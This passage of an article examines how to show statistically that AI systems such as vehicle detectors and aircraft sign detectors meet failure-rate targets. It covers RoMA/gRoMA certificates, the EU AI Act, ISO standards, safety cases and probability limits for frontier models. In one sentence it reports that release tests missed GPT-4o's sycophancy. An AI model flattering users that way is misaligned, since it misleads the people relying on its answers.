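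Most of this saving depends on the backup catching 99.9% of the vehicles that the detector misses, which may be the hardest ones to see. If the backup catches only 90% of those, the detector can miss no more than 1 vehicle in 200,000. Measuring the backup on real misses would require about 3,000 of them, and a detector that misses 1 vehicle in 2,000 would need 6 million encounters to produce that many. The developer would then save no testing compared with testing the whole system, unless there is another way to produce realistic misses or good reason to believe that the detector and backup fail independently.

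Werling and colleagues propose three separate detection systems, using a camera, radar and a laser sensor, with the car braking if at least two detect the vehicle. If the systems fail independently, each can be allowed to miss about 1 vehicle in 2,450. In another example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, which gives the combination an estimated failure probability of 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the combination would take about 100,000 encounters. But if road spray blinds two sensors together in one encounter in a million, those failures alone are twice the failure rate allowed for the blocked lane, and a test of 1,000 encounters would almost certainly not reveal them. The researchers suggest training each detection system on separate data, which makes shared mistakes less likely, but spray could still blind two sensors at once.

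Pai works out a similar budget for the aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system confirms a sign when its network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. If the images were independent, the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of them and the system would still meet this requirement. Pai sets the network's limit at 10%, at which the system would miss about 1 sign in 20,000. He calculates that measuring the network's error rate closely enough would take 26,393 independent test images.

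But successive images of the same sign are far from independent. If the network missed 10% of signs in all 12 images and never missed the others, the system would also miss 10%, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges this and uses the calculation only to set requirements, which developers must then verify on realistic image sequences. Showing that the system meets the original target would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign.

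### A proposal for statistical certificates

AI regulators rarely set a maximum failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority choose the maximum failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to, because deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgment. The developer would then have to show through testing that the system stays below the limit. Anyone could repeat the test after an update without seeing the model's internals.

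The test uses an existing tool called RoMA, which estimates how often small random changes to one input make a classifier fail:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, within the permitted range of changes.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again.
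4. Use the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross the failure threshold.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one class, such as images of pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

On the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. For language models tested with random typing errors, the values often failed the bell-curve check, so the guarantee did not apply in those cases. Two estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values.

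That accuracy is useful for failure rates of a few per cent, but Levy and Perl apply the method to a car's emergency braking with a target of one in a billion. On a bell curve, such an event lies six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand copies will almost never include a value that far out, so the check in step 3 can't show whether the curve is accurate at that distance. The margin for sampling error is an even larger obstacle. With the inequality they use, reducing this margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or over 70,000 years at a million images a second.

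The braking example reports no measured failure rate. Its target is also per hour of driving, whereas gRoMA gives a probability per altered image, and a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. gRoMA samples only images that the network classifies correctly before any change, so a network that missed 5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions could get a perfect score. A regulator could still follow the proposal in having the authority set the limit and the developer supply the evidence, but use a different statistical test.

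### What European law and the ISO standards ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and, as Levy and Perl note, doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. Article 15 also wouldn't apply directly to their braking system, because the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the rules for those sectors.

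The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the original text, Article 15 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027.

The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. They help a developer choose and document a method, but they don't set a pass mark. A developer could follow Part 2 correctly and still prove robustness only to input changes far smaller than those the network will meet in use.

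### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that different methods can support. For the blocked lane, fleet records can show how often the situation arises, and accident statistics can show how often such a crash is fatal. Tests can measure how often each sensor misses the vehicle, and a proof can show that the voting program is correct. Engineers also have to argue that the sensors rarely fail together. Contracts between components are one way to state what each part of the argument assumes about the others.

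The weakest of these claims can matter more than all the rest. Suppose the argument leads to a failure rate of one in a billion, but an assessor sees a 1% chance that the sensors share a weakness, in which case the rate would be 1 in 100,000. The assessor's overall estimate is then about

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

or 100 times the target. Testing each sensor separately for longer would hardly change this figure. The developer would need better evidence about shared failures.

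In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that a few developers of the most advanced AI models, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have started using safety cases for specific risks. They also report doubts about whether the approach suits such models. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology with well-understood hazards, and the cases are less useful when risks are numerous or poorly defined. A safety case for GPT-4o that covered only the hazards in OpenAI's release tests would have missed the model's sycophancy.

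### Should frontier developers state probabilities?

According to Ziosi and colleagues, most frontier developers mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or stop a release. One example would be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of these developers don't express their limits as probabilities. By contrast, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

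The main argument for setting limits on the probability of harm is that capability is only part of risk. If two models are equally capable and have equally good safeguards, but 1,000 people try to misuse one and only 10 the other, the first is likely to cause far more harm. Such a limit also shows how much risk a company accepts, so outsiders can compare companies and challenge their choices.

A fixed limit on risk would also expose gradual increases and eventually stop them. Many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, which may be their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases in a row can pass while the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level.

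The main objection to numerical estimates is the lack of data. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, so an estimate has to combine expert judgments about several steps. If there are five steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. A precise figure would then give false confidence. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express as a probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts both numerical estimates and ratings such as "moderate". It also requires developers to add a safety margin to their thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues say they often fail to do.

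These objections are convincing against using a figure such as one in a million as a pass mark, because nobody could tell whether a model met it, but much weaker against publishing a range and the reasoning behind it. Researchers have already done this kind of modelling for nine cyberattack scenarios, dividing each attack into steps and estimating how much AI helps with each. A developer could use such estimates to choose its capability thresholds, then base each release decision on tests of the model's capabilities and safeguards.

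Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe could also be applied to AI, without anyone having to estimate a probability. Under such a rule, a developer couldn't rely on a model's refusals alone to keep someone from getting help with a biological weapon.
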